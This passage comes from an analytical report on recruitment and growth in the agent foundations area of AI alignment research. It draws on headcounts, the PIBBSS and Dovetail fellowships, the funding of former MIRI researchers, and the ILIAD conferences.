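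The names are more useful as a record of who stayed. All 14 people whom the 2024 review named for these agendas appear again in 2025. If researchers behaved like Wentworth's Alice, some of them should have left. But the reviewers start each year from the previous year's list, so they may carry over people who have become less active, and someone who gives up after three months would probably never have made the list. Still, people who become established in this research do not seem to leave it quickly.

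### Did the neighbouring topics grow faster?

In the reviews, developmental interpretability and representation geometry grew from 10 FTEs in 2023 to between 20 and 100 in 2025, while the learning-theoretic agenda gained one person. At first sight, this difference counts against the recruitment and publication claims.

Much of this apparent growth comes from broader categories. The first of these entries covered only Timaeus in 2023 and 2024, and the second covered only Simplex in 2024. In 2025 Arb Research widened both to include university groups that study similar questions. Many of those groups must have existed already. The organisations show no clear growth. Timaeus had about 10 FTEs according to the 2023 and 2024 reviews, and 8 in 2025 according to McAleese.

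Comparing how quickly groups grew after they started is more reliable. Timaeus opened in 2023 and had about 10 FTEs by the end of that year. McAleese's list dates CORAL to 2017, and after eight years Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda had 3. The two groups shared donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, and their members post on the same forums. This favours the view that the problems themselves limited growth, since one small community staffed a new mathematical topic quickly and an older one slowly. But Timaeus also had more money. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists publicly announced funding of about $700,000 for Timaeus for 2023 and 2024, against $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda. Two groups are also too few to separate a topic's appeal from its founders' energy. The topics people choose to present at conferences are a better guide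 to that appeal.

### The people whom the counts miss

McAleese's 2022 count of roughly 300 technical researchers included a group called "Other", with about 80 independent researchers, academics and participants in training programmes. McAleese found them by looking up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in the previous six months. The 2025 list has no such group, though it includes a few such people individually.

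This omission matters more for agent foundations than for most topics, because MIRI's team became independent researchers in 2024. McAleese subtracted all 10 FTEs when the team left. The 2024 review listed "MIRI Agent Foundations" among inactive projects, with a note that some members were still working on alignment elsewhere. The 2025 review credited Demski with new work on tiling and Scott Garrabrant with a paper on causality between levels of abstraction.

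Whether the field shrank depends on how many of the ten carried on. If none did, the count fell from 18 to 8. If all of them did, 18 FTEs remained in 2025, and Altair's correction for Dovetail puts the figure before the split at 15, so the field would have grown slightly. The actual 2025 count is probably between 8 and 18.

The counts also end too soon after the split to show much about its effects. McAleese finished counting in September 2025, about fifteen months after the team left MIRI, and the latest review covers work up to the end of November 2025. There seems to be no count for 2026. A student who decided to enter the field in the summer of 2024 might not yet have been listed on any team's page when these counts were made.

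Academics are the hardest group to count. Arb Research collected papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 known safety researchers, and posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A philosopher who publishes on decision theory, or a logician who works on self-reference, will usually not appear in any of these sources. If the insularity explanation is right and the problems have started to reach outsiders, the number of such academics should have risen. The available headcounts would miss most of them, because the counts mainly cover venues where the founding community and its neighbours publish.

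## What happened when PIBBSS recruited from other disciplines?

PIBBSS tried to recruit academics whom headcounts of the field tend to miss. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded it in 2021 as Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Its organisers knew of no other programme that offered researchers who study such systems a way into technical AI safety. If outsiders had stayed away from agent foundations mainly because nobody invited them, PIBBSS should have brought some in.

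### The fellowship's design

The founders reasoned that many sciences already study intelligent behaviour, in brains, animal groups, economies and evolving populations, and that some of this knowledge should carry over to AI. They expected the analogies between these systems and AI to fail in places and wanted fellows to watch for that. They hoped each fellow would bring new ideas to an alignment researcher and some fellows would stay in the field.

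The fellowship lasts about three months. Fellows are typically finishing a PhD or working as postdocs, and the organisers match most of them with an experienced alignment researcher for a project that connects their fields. In 2022 the fellows first spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk, then received $3,000 a month and met at two retreats. PIBBSS had alignment researchers supervise the scientists, whereas MacDermott's "reverse MATS" would have sent a junior alignment researcher to assist a senior scientist. The PIBBSS arrangement gave the existing community more say over the problems.

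| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | at least 9 |
| Seniority | mixed, some with little research experience | mostly late PhD or postdoc | higher again on average |
| Time together | retreats, optional office in Prague | six weeks in Prague | three months in London |

The organisers' retrospectives do not give the number of applicants, so outsiders can't calculate an admission rate or tell whether interest grew.

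### What the organisers found

PIBBSS had 20 fellows in 2022: about five philosophers, four people from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Before the programme, sceptics doubted that people from such varied fields would commit to alignment. PIBBSS reported that this fear had not come true so far, though it was too early to be sure. The organisers thought that 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress and that the programme had made a real difference to 12. They counted several kinds of difference, including changed research directions, new jobs and work on building the field, so 12 is not the number who moved into AI safety.

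The organisers also found that fellows who worked on agent foundations, complex systems or the nature of minds made progress most consistently. Those who tried to apply their knowledge to aligning present machine-learning systems had the most trouble. The organisers attributed the difference to vocabulary. A decision theorist or information theorist already asks questions much like those in agent foundations. A biologist who wants to explain neural networks through evolution must first work out which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of training, and nobody has a good enough account of that yet. The machine-learning projects that went well mostly had fellows who already knew machine learning.

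This is limited evidence against one version of the problem explanation, that the problems were too badly posed for outsiders to start on. If that were true, newcomers should have found agent foundations unusually hard, but they found it easier than most of the alternatives. However, the organisers and mentors were judging "research momentum" after three months, which a project can gain quickly without ever producing a result, and only about half of the projects on agents, complex systems and minds had it.

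Written output was the programme's main weakness in 2022. When a reader asked why the retrospective did not link to the research, the organisers replied that much of it was unpublished. Some fellows had sent manuscripts to academic venues, some were still working, some wanted to check that publishing would be safe, and some had worked mainly to inform their mentors. The organisers suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for papers when forum posts would have spread their ideas sooner. For 2023, they planned to support writing more and to be more careful about admitting people with conflicting incentives.

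PIBBSS existed to bring in academics, but its organisers saw a wish to publish academically as partly a drawback and planned to consider it in admissions. Academic publishing is slow, which gave them a practical reason. For example, one project from the 2022 fellowship, a study of intrinsic motivation by Sandbrink and colleagues, appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024. But a programme that discourages academic papers will tend to attract people who are already prepared to leave academia.

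The changes for 2023 seem to have helped. In *Retrospective*, Ammann and Dušan Nešić (2024) reported that the fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than the previous cohort. Fellows wrote three reports each on their project's goals and progress, and the programme ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. All but one of the 18 fellows submitted written work. More fellows than expected stayed committed to AI risk, but Ammann and Nešić did not say how many. Some joined safety organisations or other training programmes, and some taught university courses on AI safety. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, moved into the field and published a proposal to make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks.

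The 2024 fellows were again more senior than the previous cohort and produced more work that was ready to publish. Matthew Clarke, for example, came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a neural network's internal activity into simpler features. He found that these features do not appear independently of each other, contrary to what researchers often assume. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. PIBBSS wanted a better balance of research directions across the cohort, which it considered the programme's usual strength, along with closer ties among the fellows and more help after the fellowship ended. A tight budget had also forced it to drop the closing retreat.

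The imbalance probably reflects a turn towards existing AI models. At least four of the twelve projects in 2024 worked directly with language models. Ammann later wrote that roughly 10 to 15% of a cohort should do experimental machine learning, and that she would start to worry about losing something essential to PIBBSS if the share rose above 20%.

### Affiliates, a new name and later cohorts

In January 2024, PIBBSS began hosting research affiliates, whom it supported for longer than a summer. It wanted them to develop their own agendas and produce substantial results that others could assess. That spring, it had five affiliates and was moving away from general recruitment towards research directions that its own staff found promising (PIBBSS, 2024). Ammann then left to join Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme. In *New Executive Team & Board*, Ammann announced that Lucas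 Teixeira would take over the research side and Nešić would continue to run operations.

The affiliates include the clearest cases of senior scientists entering the field. Adam Shai had spent over a decade in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford, before he applied computational mechanics to language models. He and his colleagues found that the geometry of a small trained model's internal activity matches what the theory predicts for an ideal predictor's beliefs. Shai founded Simplex and now co-leads it, according to Astera's *Adam Shai*.

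Fernando Rosas, a specialist in complex systems with more than 125 published articles, had looked at AI before and seen mostly engineers building bigger models and vague talk about policy. He had no idea how to start the work he wanted to do until he attended a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024. PIBBSS chose his account for a fundraising appeal, but it describes exactly the barrier in the recruitment claim. However, he joined to study how deep learning works, and Shai also succeeded in studying neural networks, so neither case shows that the same invitation would have filled the narrow field.

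The organisation later renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and kept PIBBSS as the name of the fellowship. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, had earlier recommended a grant of $239,000 for the fellowship. In April 2025 it recommended three more totalling $1,686,290, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). The 2025 cohort also had a track on cooperation among AI systems, with up to six planned fellows funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation.

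In 2026 PrincInt held a summer fellowship in London and planned its first winter fellowship, for about 20 people in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS (2026) invited applications from mathematicians, neuroscientists, linguists, and scholars of media and the humanities. PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. These posts are a much more familiar career step for academics than a summer stipend, but they are for work on the mathematics of interpretability.

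AI Safety South Africa has since copied the fellowship's method for a programme on cooperative AI, which ended in Cape Town in April 2026. It accepted 10 fellows, about 1% of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, which implies roughly a thousand applications. Vincent Conitzer was one of the mentors. One fellow, Akash Kundu, studied how agents can cooperate because they are similar, which is close to the old question of how an agent should act towards its own copies. A fellowship on a subject close to agent foundations can therefore attract many applicants, although many of them may have wanted any funded post in AI.

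### How many fellows worked on agent foundations?

The project lists for 2023 and 2024 describe each fellow's work in enough detail to classify it, but for 2022 only the organisers' approximate totals by topic are available. The upper estimate for the broad sense in 2022 includes the roughly five fellows whom the organisers assigned to agent foundations, plus those who worked on complex systems and on minds.

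| Cohort | Fellows | Narrow sense | Broad sense, including narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | unknown, at most about 5 | about 5 to 11 |
| 2023 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 3 to 8 | 18 to 24 |

The two narrow projects of 2023 were close to MIRI's original agenda. Martín Soto worked on "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for every situation in advance instead of reconsidering each time it learns something. He wanted to extend this to what an agent learns by doing mathematics, and looked for an algorithm with a list of desirable properties. He found one that had many of these properties but lacked some important ones, and he also worked out which properties conflict.

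Cecilia Wood studied agents that can rewrite their own goals or ways of deciding. Standard theory assumes that agents always maximise expected utility. Wood used a broader framework to ask whether an agent designed to optimise less aggressively would stay that way if it could change itself. One such agent, a "quantiliser", picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. Wood's question combines self-trust with corrigibility, since a safeguard is of little use if the agent would choose to remove it.

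In 2024 Magdalena Wache worked on a mathematical account of causes that operate at different levels of detail, such as atoms and the objects they make up. Her work counts as narrow here because Scott Garrabrant had been working on the same subject, which grew out of attempts to describe agents without a fixed border. A stricter reader could move it to the broad column.

The other broad projects are more varied. In 2023, Aysja Johnson studied abstraction and what living things have in common, Brady Pelkey compared causal theories of goal-directed behaviour, and George Deane and Giles Howdle examined systems that regard themselves as having intentions. Tom Ringstrom modelled deception mathematically, Urte Laukaityte studied the role of memory in looking ahead, and Guillaume Corlouer tested singular learning theory. The 2024 projects also included Mateusz Bagiński's analysis of concepts of mind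 and agency, Nadine Spychala's work on measures of emergence, and Yevgeny Liokumovich's work on singular learning theory. Perhaps two fifths of the fellows worked in the broad field and very few in the narrow one, and reclassifying two or three borderline projects would not change that overall picture.

The amount of work was also small. Three fellows working three months each spent a total of nine person-months on the narrow problems in 2023 and 2024 combined. Even the 24 fellows in the broad field add up to only six person-years. MacDermott's point that there has been too little effort to judge also applies here.

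### Who was still there a year later?

There is very little public information about what fellows did next. The retrospectives were published too soon to cover it, and in later accounts the organisers did not report what Soto, Wood or Wache were researching a year after their fellowships. It is therefore unclear how many of the three, if any, kept working on the narrow problems.

There is more evidence of what a few fellows from the broad group did or planned next. Corlouer became an affiliate and by mid-2024 had co-written an information-theoretic study of lying in language models, so he had moved from theory towards experiments in under a year. Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics in Toronto, planned in 2024 to direct his own students towards singular learning theory. If he did, that would be uptake inside a university. Neither case concerns the narrow problems.

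PrincInt advertises "over 73" alumni who have gone on to government, AI safety labs, universities and independent research. This figure seems to include nearly everyone who ever took part, so it probably isn't a success rate. Fifty people had completed the fellowship by 2024, and the 2025 cohort would have brought the total to roughly 70. The figure also counts academics who returned to academic posts, whatever they study there.

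PrincInt's home page, *Connecting scientists*, includes accounts from six former fellows of what the programme did for them. Jan Kirchner, a former neuroscientist, is a researcher at Anthropic, Agustín Martinez Suñé is a postdoc at Oxford, and Eleni Angelou has a fellowship in AI governance. Weil is still a law professor and Joel Christoph an economist. Daniel Herrmann, a fellow in 2022, is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and says that the fellowship still influences his work. Of the six, he is closest to the outsider that the insularity explanation predicts, because he has a secure academic post and a lasting interest, though he does not say whether he works on agent foundations. PrincInt chose these six to impress applicants, so their careers are good evidence that fellows can move into AI safety but a poor guide to how many do.

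### A funder's case, and the choice of mentors

Ryan Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). MATS, which Kidd helps to run, chooses participants to suit its mentors' existing plans. He thought the field also needed a home for basic research that was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected. He also valued "connectors", people who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He named Shai, Soto and Weil as highlights among the experienced academics PIBBSS had recruited.

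The examples support Kidd's claim about recruitment, but only Soto's work was on the original problems. Kidd also estimated that connectors need 12 to 24 months of development, which he gave as a reason ten weeks at MATS is too short. A three-month fellowship is nearly as short, so this part of his argument applies better to the affiliates.

Kidd admitted that he did not know how to evaluate such research and had not examined how PIBBSS selected people. He relied partly on his respect for Nešić and Ammann and on the organisation's sympathy with effective altruism. That may have been sensible, but PIBBSS, a programme for outsiders, therefore got this grant partly through the trust between insiders that the insularity explanation describes.

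His main worry was that PIBBSS would abandon unusual ideas for mainstream interpretability. Ammann replied that she had not been entirely happy with the research output of the first two years. She had seen many appealing theories fail to become useful because the theorists had no feedback from the world to show them where to go next or whether they were making progress. She still believed in theory, but wanted theorists to find ways of testing it. Teixeira went further and preferred quick experiments on current AI models to the usual agent foundations approach of starting with philosophy, then moving to mathematics and only then to engineering. But MIRI's change of direction had persuaded Teixeira that PIBBSS should perhaps also host work that didn't fit this preference.

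This is some of the better evidence that the problems themselves limited the field's growth by providing too little feedback. Ammann had every reason to want the experiment with outsiders to succeed, and she blamed the lack of feedback rather than a lack of talent or access. Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira answered that Carnot and Shannon had surely benefited from the industrial technology around them. Both could be right, since researchers may need feedback from the real world without needing it quickly, but a three-month fellowship favours people who can get it quickly.

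Ammann's conclusion also led the organisers to prefer projects with experiments, so fewer fellows would have worked on pure theory even if applicants' interests had stayed the same. The fall from two narrow projects in 2023 to one in 2024 therefore can't show that newcomers were giving up, and it is too small to mean much anyway.

Critics could also object that many of PIBBSS's mentors, like Benson-Tilsen in 2022, came from the existing community. PIBBSS advertised Wentworth, Demski, Jan Kulveit and David Dalrymple, the head of Safeguarded AI, as past mentors, and Teixeira said that mentors made the final decisions on fellows. So, except for the handful who worked alone, a physicist or philosopher had to interest someone already in alignment. Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS should open its selection process to comment, but did not want comments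 only from the AI safety community. Von Stengel also thought this kind of research lacked a venue devoted mainly to basic questions.

These mentors made PIBBSS a better test of recruitment, though, because fellows could work with people who knew the original problems very well. Demski, then at MIRI, mentored Soto and gave him a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment. If lack of access to such mentors had been the only obstacle, more fellows might have chosen those problems.

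The number of fellows who could work on narrow projects depended on the mentors' time. In 2023 most mentors supervised one fellow and some supervised two, and Ammann and Nešić described mentorship as a bottleneck for the whole field. If only two of the eleven mentors wanted to supervise narrow projects, the programme had room for two to four fellows on such projects, however many applicants wanted to work on them. Candidates describe their research interests when they apply, so the applications could show whether there were more such applicants than places, but the organisers have not published a breakdown.

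## How have independent researchers and small groups recruited?

PIBBSS could offer newcomers a stipend, a mentor and the company of other fellows. The people who had worked on the original problems at MIRI could offer none of this after June 2024, because they first had to find their own salaries. Very small groups living from one grant to the next did most of the recruiting.

### The former MIRI team

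Abram Demski had been out of work for just over a month when he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Discussions about the team's future, then grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of his research time that year. People inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research, so he planned to keep working on tiling, or self-trust. He also opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest tier to earn a salary.

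He described what happened next in *Understanding Trust*, a proposal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants, had advanced him $10,000 and then turned down his main application. He wanted $144,000 for a year's work, and Patreon was bringing in about $2,000 a month, a sixth of that rate. He eventually found a private donor and expected to receive about $100,000, but working out how to transfer the money took about six months and required lawyers.

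Demski took on four students through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which participants join a researcher's project for about three months, and they helped him improve a paper. He also applied to mentor at MATS, which was bringing large numbers of people into other kinds of safety research, but he was not accepted. He did not lack contacts, since he had worked on MIRI's team for seven years and had mentored at MATS before.

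When Demski wrote the proposal in late 2024, he knew of nobody else still working on tiling except his prospective students. He thought short timelines were part of the reason, since the results were far from yielding practical advice and such abstract research often takes decades to find an application. The people who had left understood the problem well, so their departure fits Wentworth's story about Alice. But MIRI had also stopped paying for the work, and some of them might have stayed if the funding had continued.

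At least one PIBBSS fellow, Martín Soto, may have continued with the narrow problems for a year. Demski wrote that he and Soto had worked "last summer" on combining updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty. If he meant the summer of 2024, that was a year after Soto's fellowship. They had not published any of this work.

Demski also criticised MIRI's secrecy, which had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He thought secret research moves much more slowly because it gets less feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He planned to write more in public and let anyone listen to some of his research calls. His criticism, which drew on his own experience at MIRI, supports the publication claim.

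Sam Eisenstat had more success with funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $593,000 for the "Eisenstat Research Program", more than twice the $276,000 for Timaeus. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which supporters had set up partly to raise money for former members of the team, received recommendations totalling $244,000.

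This money was not fully independent of MIRI, which was to receive half of Eisenstat's grant on the programme's behalf. Soares and Bourgon were also among the six evaluators on the track that recommended $251,000 of the money, though they may have had no part in that decision. It is unclear who paid for Scott Garrabrant's work in this period.

In the summer of 2026, Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would work together at Resolution, continuing research in the spirit of the MIRI team. Resolution is a nonprofit founded by researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. It hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its money comes largely from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M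 grant from Coefficient Giving*.

The new team's first projects concern how minds form concepts, when agents should trust each other, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen doubted that this work would be very useful if superintelligence arrived soon, and considered slowing the race towards it a higher priority in general. The team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI could speed up its research.

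Gillen plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later. Resolution's founders said they did not currently plan to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring, and admitted that this might reduce opportunities for beginners. The organisation's research directors have a lot of freedom over hiring, so the agent foundations team may be able to make an exception.

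In the two years before that, hardly anyone working on the narrow problems could offer a newcomer a salary, so the small number of recruits in those years is weak evidence about how attractive the problems are. Resolution could provide a better test, but its team is too new to have produced results.

### Dovetail's first fellowship

Alex Altair started doing independent research at the beginning of 2022, without an adviser or teammates. He had been around the AI risk community since about 2010, had been a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar, and had dropped out of college twice. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he compared his position to the start of a PhD. He expected to have something he could write up as a paper by the end of his third year, and hoped for a substantial body of results by the end of his sixth.

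Altair chose not to work on decision theory or game theory, because MIRI had already studied them comparatively well and they had never interested him much. He wanted to define optimisation and agency mathematically. For example, he asked whether anything that achieves its goals across many environments must contain a model of its environment. So although his group, Dovetail, is central to agent foundations in the broad sense, its recruits did not join to work on most of MIRI's original problems.

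He first tried leading other people in an AI Safety Camp project. In September 2024, he advertised for someone to work with him, having won a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. *Work with me on agent foundations* (2024) offered $25 an hour for about 20 hours of remote work a week over three months. Applicants filled in a form, had a 20-minute conversation, then an hour-long interview, and were paid $200 to write a research proposal, which they discussed in a final interview.

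Fourteen people applied to the Dovetail fellowship. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and a participant from his AI Safety Camp project joined them automatically. He was very impressed by the applicants and wished he had more money to give out. But a group with one mentor can also lose good candidates because they don't suit that mentor. Altair wrote in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) that he turned people down because they lacked mathematical skill, had interests too far from his own, or were too advanced for him to help.

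The applicants fell into two fairly distinct groups. Some already belonged in spirit to the agent foundations and LessWrong community, and others seemed to be applying for anything related to AI. Altair suspected that the second group had seen his posts of the advertisement in large Slack workspaces. If so, he had reached people outside the community, but few of them cared about agent foundations.

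This counts somewhat against the recruitment claim, but a job advertisement is a poor introduction to a field. Altair found his research hard to explain concisely, and told applicants that the best way to learn whether it would interest them was to read his other writing and then talk to him. People who already read LessWrong had a large advantage.

By mid-February 2025, he had spent about $24,000 of the $60,000 grant on paying the four fellows for about 1,000 hours of research, or roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. A website, illustrations, copy-editing and a series of talks cost another $3,840. The fellows had worked fewer hours than he had planned, which left money to extend the fellowship by several months.

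The fellows wrote eight main posts for LessWrong. Four explained existing research, two contained small original results, and two developed ideas that the fellows had not yet made mathematically precise. They wrote no papers, which Altair attributed mainly to a lack of results. He thought that in most comparable projects that did lead to papers, people could train a small model and run an experiment within three months, and that others had leaders, such as professors with their own labs, who had already done enough research to hand out smaller pieces of it.

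Altair thought the alignment community was mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues, and he was open to the argument that aiming for papers would produce more results. But he did not think a better publishing culture would have produced papers from this fellowship, because there was not yet anything to publish. His account supports the view that the problems themselves limited growth more than the view that the publishing culture did, though he also blamed his own lack of skill and said that other researchers had got similar results in three months.

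He acknowledged that he had missed his own target by not producing a result after three years of research, and that he could not keep up with the technical details of four separate projects. He regretted letting everyone choose a different project, since some fellows would probably have been just as happy working together. He still seemed to be a reasonably good fit for leading researchers, and was considering doing only that.

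### Public money and larger cohorts

Dovetail's next fellowships had a new funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that backs ambitious research. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail among 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each and names Alfred Harwood as the person responsible. Harwood was a fellow in the first cohort and now leads the group with Altair.

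| | First fellowship, 2024–25 | Second, 2025–26 | Third, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Long-Term Future Fund | ARIA | ARIA |
| Pay | $25 an hour | £36,000 a year, pro rata | £30 an hour (£62,400 a year) |
| Initial length | 3 months | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Extension | several months | up to a year for some | only if funding allowed |
| Location | anywhere | UK preferred | UK residents only |
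| Fellows | 4 | at least 7 | about 4 to 6 planned |

Dovetail (2025) invited fellowship applications from people ranging from keen undergraduates to postdocs looking for a way into AI safety, provided they were ready for research at the level of graduate mathematics. The fellows started around November 2025, and several gave public talks on their projects in January and February 2026.

ARIA's money allowed Dovetail to grow, but its conditions meant that the 2026 fellowship could accept only UK residents, who had to finish by mid-August (Dovetail, 2026). Altair and Harwood estimated that newcomers need about six weeks to understand how the concepts relate to the research problems. That leaves about four weeks of a ten-week fellowship for research, so a fellow without an extension has little chance of finding out whether the problems are tractable.

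ARIA is more independent of the founding community than Dovetail's first funder, but it still has ties to it. The grant came through Safeguarded AI, where both Dalrymple and Ammann had links to PIBBSS. It helped that people in government research already took this kind of mathematics seriously, since the general public funding system might have been harder to persuade.

### CORAL and Orthogonal

Vanessa Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), looks for people with more experience. She offered to mentor PIBBSS fellows in the summer of 2026, but required applicants to have proved nontrivial original theorems and expected most of them to be PhD students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. The best fellows might get a paid research fellowship at CORAL if it had the money.

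Kosoy said that her agenda had many research directions people could start on immediately and mainly needed more researchers. A newcomer typically writes a more rigorous explanation of one of her ideas and perhaps proves some basic results about it. Such projects are a partial answer to the complaint that nobody can divide agent foundations into manageable pieces, but they have not been enough to make the group large.

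Like Demski, Kosoy has relied on other organisations to find students. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit that supported related work at the time, reported results by MATS scholars on infra-Bayesianism and on the time complexity of simple computing machines. ALTER was already separating this research from its other projects. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL, and ARIA has given Kosoy's agenda one of its 15 small grants.

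Tamsin Leake's Orthogonal provides much less evidence for either explanation. It failed to grow, but one person's circumstances can close or double a group with about one full-time researcher.

### How the recruits found the subject

Dovetail's first fellows came from several academic fields, but mostly through programmes connected to AI safety or effective altruism. Dovetail's *Contributors* gives their backgrounds:

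- Harwood had a PhD in physics from University College London and became interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp.
- José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science in São Paulo, first heard about AI safety at Condor Camp, a camp for Brazilian students.
- Dalcy Ku, a Harvard undergraduate, had been a 2023 fellow of Atlas, a programme for talented young people with ties to effective altruism.
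- Daniel C was studying for a master's degree in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. His profile does not mention how he found the field.

Several members of the second cohort have described similar routes. Santiago Cifuentes found LessWrong in 2023 while looking for material on rationality, and Robert Adragna had read it since becoming interested in AI safety in 2024. Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate, had known about the site and AI safety for only about a year. Margot Stakenborg had studied theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, and was moving into conceptual work on interpreting neural networks after reading about it for some years.

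None of these people credited a university course or a journal article with introducing them to agent foundations. That supports the recruitment claim, since a physicist who never came across LessWrong or an AI safety programme would have had little chance of joining them. But the fellows introduced themselves on LessWrong, partly to earn the few points of "karma" that new users need to get started, so they had a reason to mention the site.

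The channels were also fairly open. Faustino came from a Brazilian student camp and Cifuentes from an internet search, and neither seems to have needed a friend at MIRI. The organisers used a similar channel for Dovetail's latest places, which they advertised on an effective altruism job board in *Research Fellowship (2026)*. The community looks open to newcomers, but only people already interested in a related subject seem to find these channels.

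### Who stayed, and on which problems?

At least one of Dovetail's first four fellows has made a career of agent foundations. Harwood went from AI Safety Camp in January 2024 to leading the group, and has co-written a paper on whether powerful agents must contain models of the world. Daniel C also seems to have continued, since Harwood later mentioned that a Daniel and Jeremy Gillen had written an explanation of a recent theory. It is unclear what Faustino and Ku did after the extension ended. It is too early to tell whether the second cohort will stay in the field, although Cifuentes was still commenting on Harwood's drafts.

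Some people have moved on from agent foundations. Einar Urdshals, who had a PhD in theoretical physics, worked on agent foundations and interpretability after AI Safety Camp. He then used singular learning theory to study small neural networks as a fellow at ERA, another training programme, according to ERA's *Our Fellows*. His move towards experiments fits the explanation that the problems themselves limited the field's growth, but he had been interested in interpretability from the start.

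*Dovetail’s agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion* lists the first cohort's topics, which included the building blocks of concepts and whether agent-like behaviour carries over to new situations. The second cohort's talks, listed in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, covered world models, computational mechanics and the structure of successful policies. Guillermo Martin's project, on when rewards can represent an agent's preferences, was the closest to decision theory. None of the known projects was mainly about logical uncertainty, self-trust or corrigibility.

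Altair had never asked these recruits to work on most of the narrow problems, so we can't conclude that they had given up on those problems. Dovetail had money for newcomers but a different research agenda. Demski, who had the original agenda, could offer four students a few months of unpaid mentoring.

The two sets of people have since moved closer together. Gillen worked with Harwood on a Dovetail project before he joined Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant at Resolution. Harwood has written an introduction to condensation, Eisenstat's theory of how minds organise information into concepts. The Resolution team is now developing the theory further.

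## What do the ILIAD conferences show about which theories attract people?

Dovetail and the former MIRI team could each take on only a handful of people, so their recruits are weak evidence of what newcomers would choose from a wider range of subjects. ILIAD, a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, has offered that range since 2024. It covers agent foundations alongside two theories from university mathematics and physics, singular learning theory and computational mechanics. Researchers in the three fields use the same forums and attend the same events. The two university theories have attracted established academics and led to two new research organisations, Timaeus and Simplex, while MIRI's original problems have attracted far fewer people.

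### The conferences

In June 2024, Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced the first ILIAD conference, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *External Events* list. The conference offered free tickets and help with travel costs, and received many more applications than it had places. About 120 people met from 28 August to 3 September at Lighthaven, the rationalist community's campus in Berkeley. The organisation that runs LessWrong also runs Lighthaven.

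Attendees could propose and lead their own sessions, but the organisers also planned five tracks. Paul Riechers led one on computational mechanics and Jesse Hoogland one on singular learning theory. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind led a track on using causal models to understand agents' incentives, and John Wentworth led one on the direction of the whole field. Daniel Herrmann, apparently the philosopher who had been a PIBBSS fellow in 2022, led the agent foundations track. If so, PIBBSS produced at least one academic who stayed close to the subject.

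Each of the three theories therefore had one track in five. Of the eleven speakers ILIAD named in advance, three worked on computational mechanics, two on singular learning theory, and three (Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Wentworth) on agent foundations. These numbers reflect how the organisers balanced the programme, not what attendees preferred. The sessions attendees proposed would be a better measure of their preferences, but there seems to be no published tally by topic.

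The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place at Lighthaven in August 2025. It replaced the planned tracks with sessions led by participants, and added the supervision of very capable AI and debate between AI systems to its topics (ILIAD, 2025). A copy of the conference's page, mistitled *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* on Longterm Wiki, lists 14 attendees. Four of them worked at or with Timaeus or Simplex. The list also includes Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, and Andrew Critch, who once worked at MIRI.

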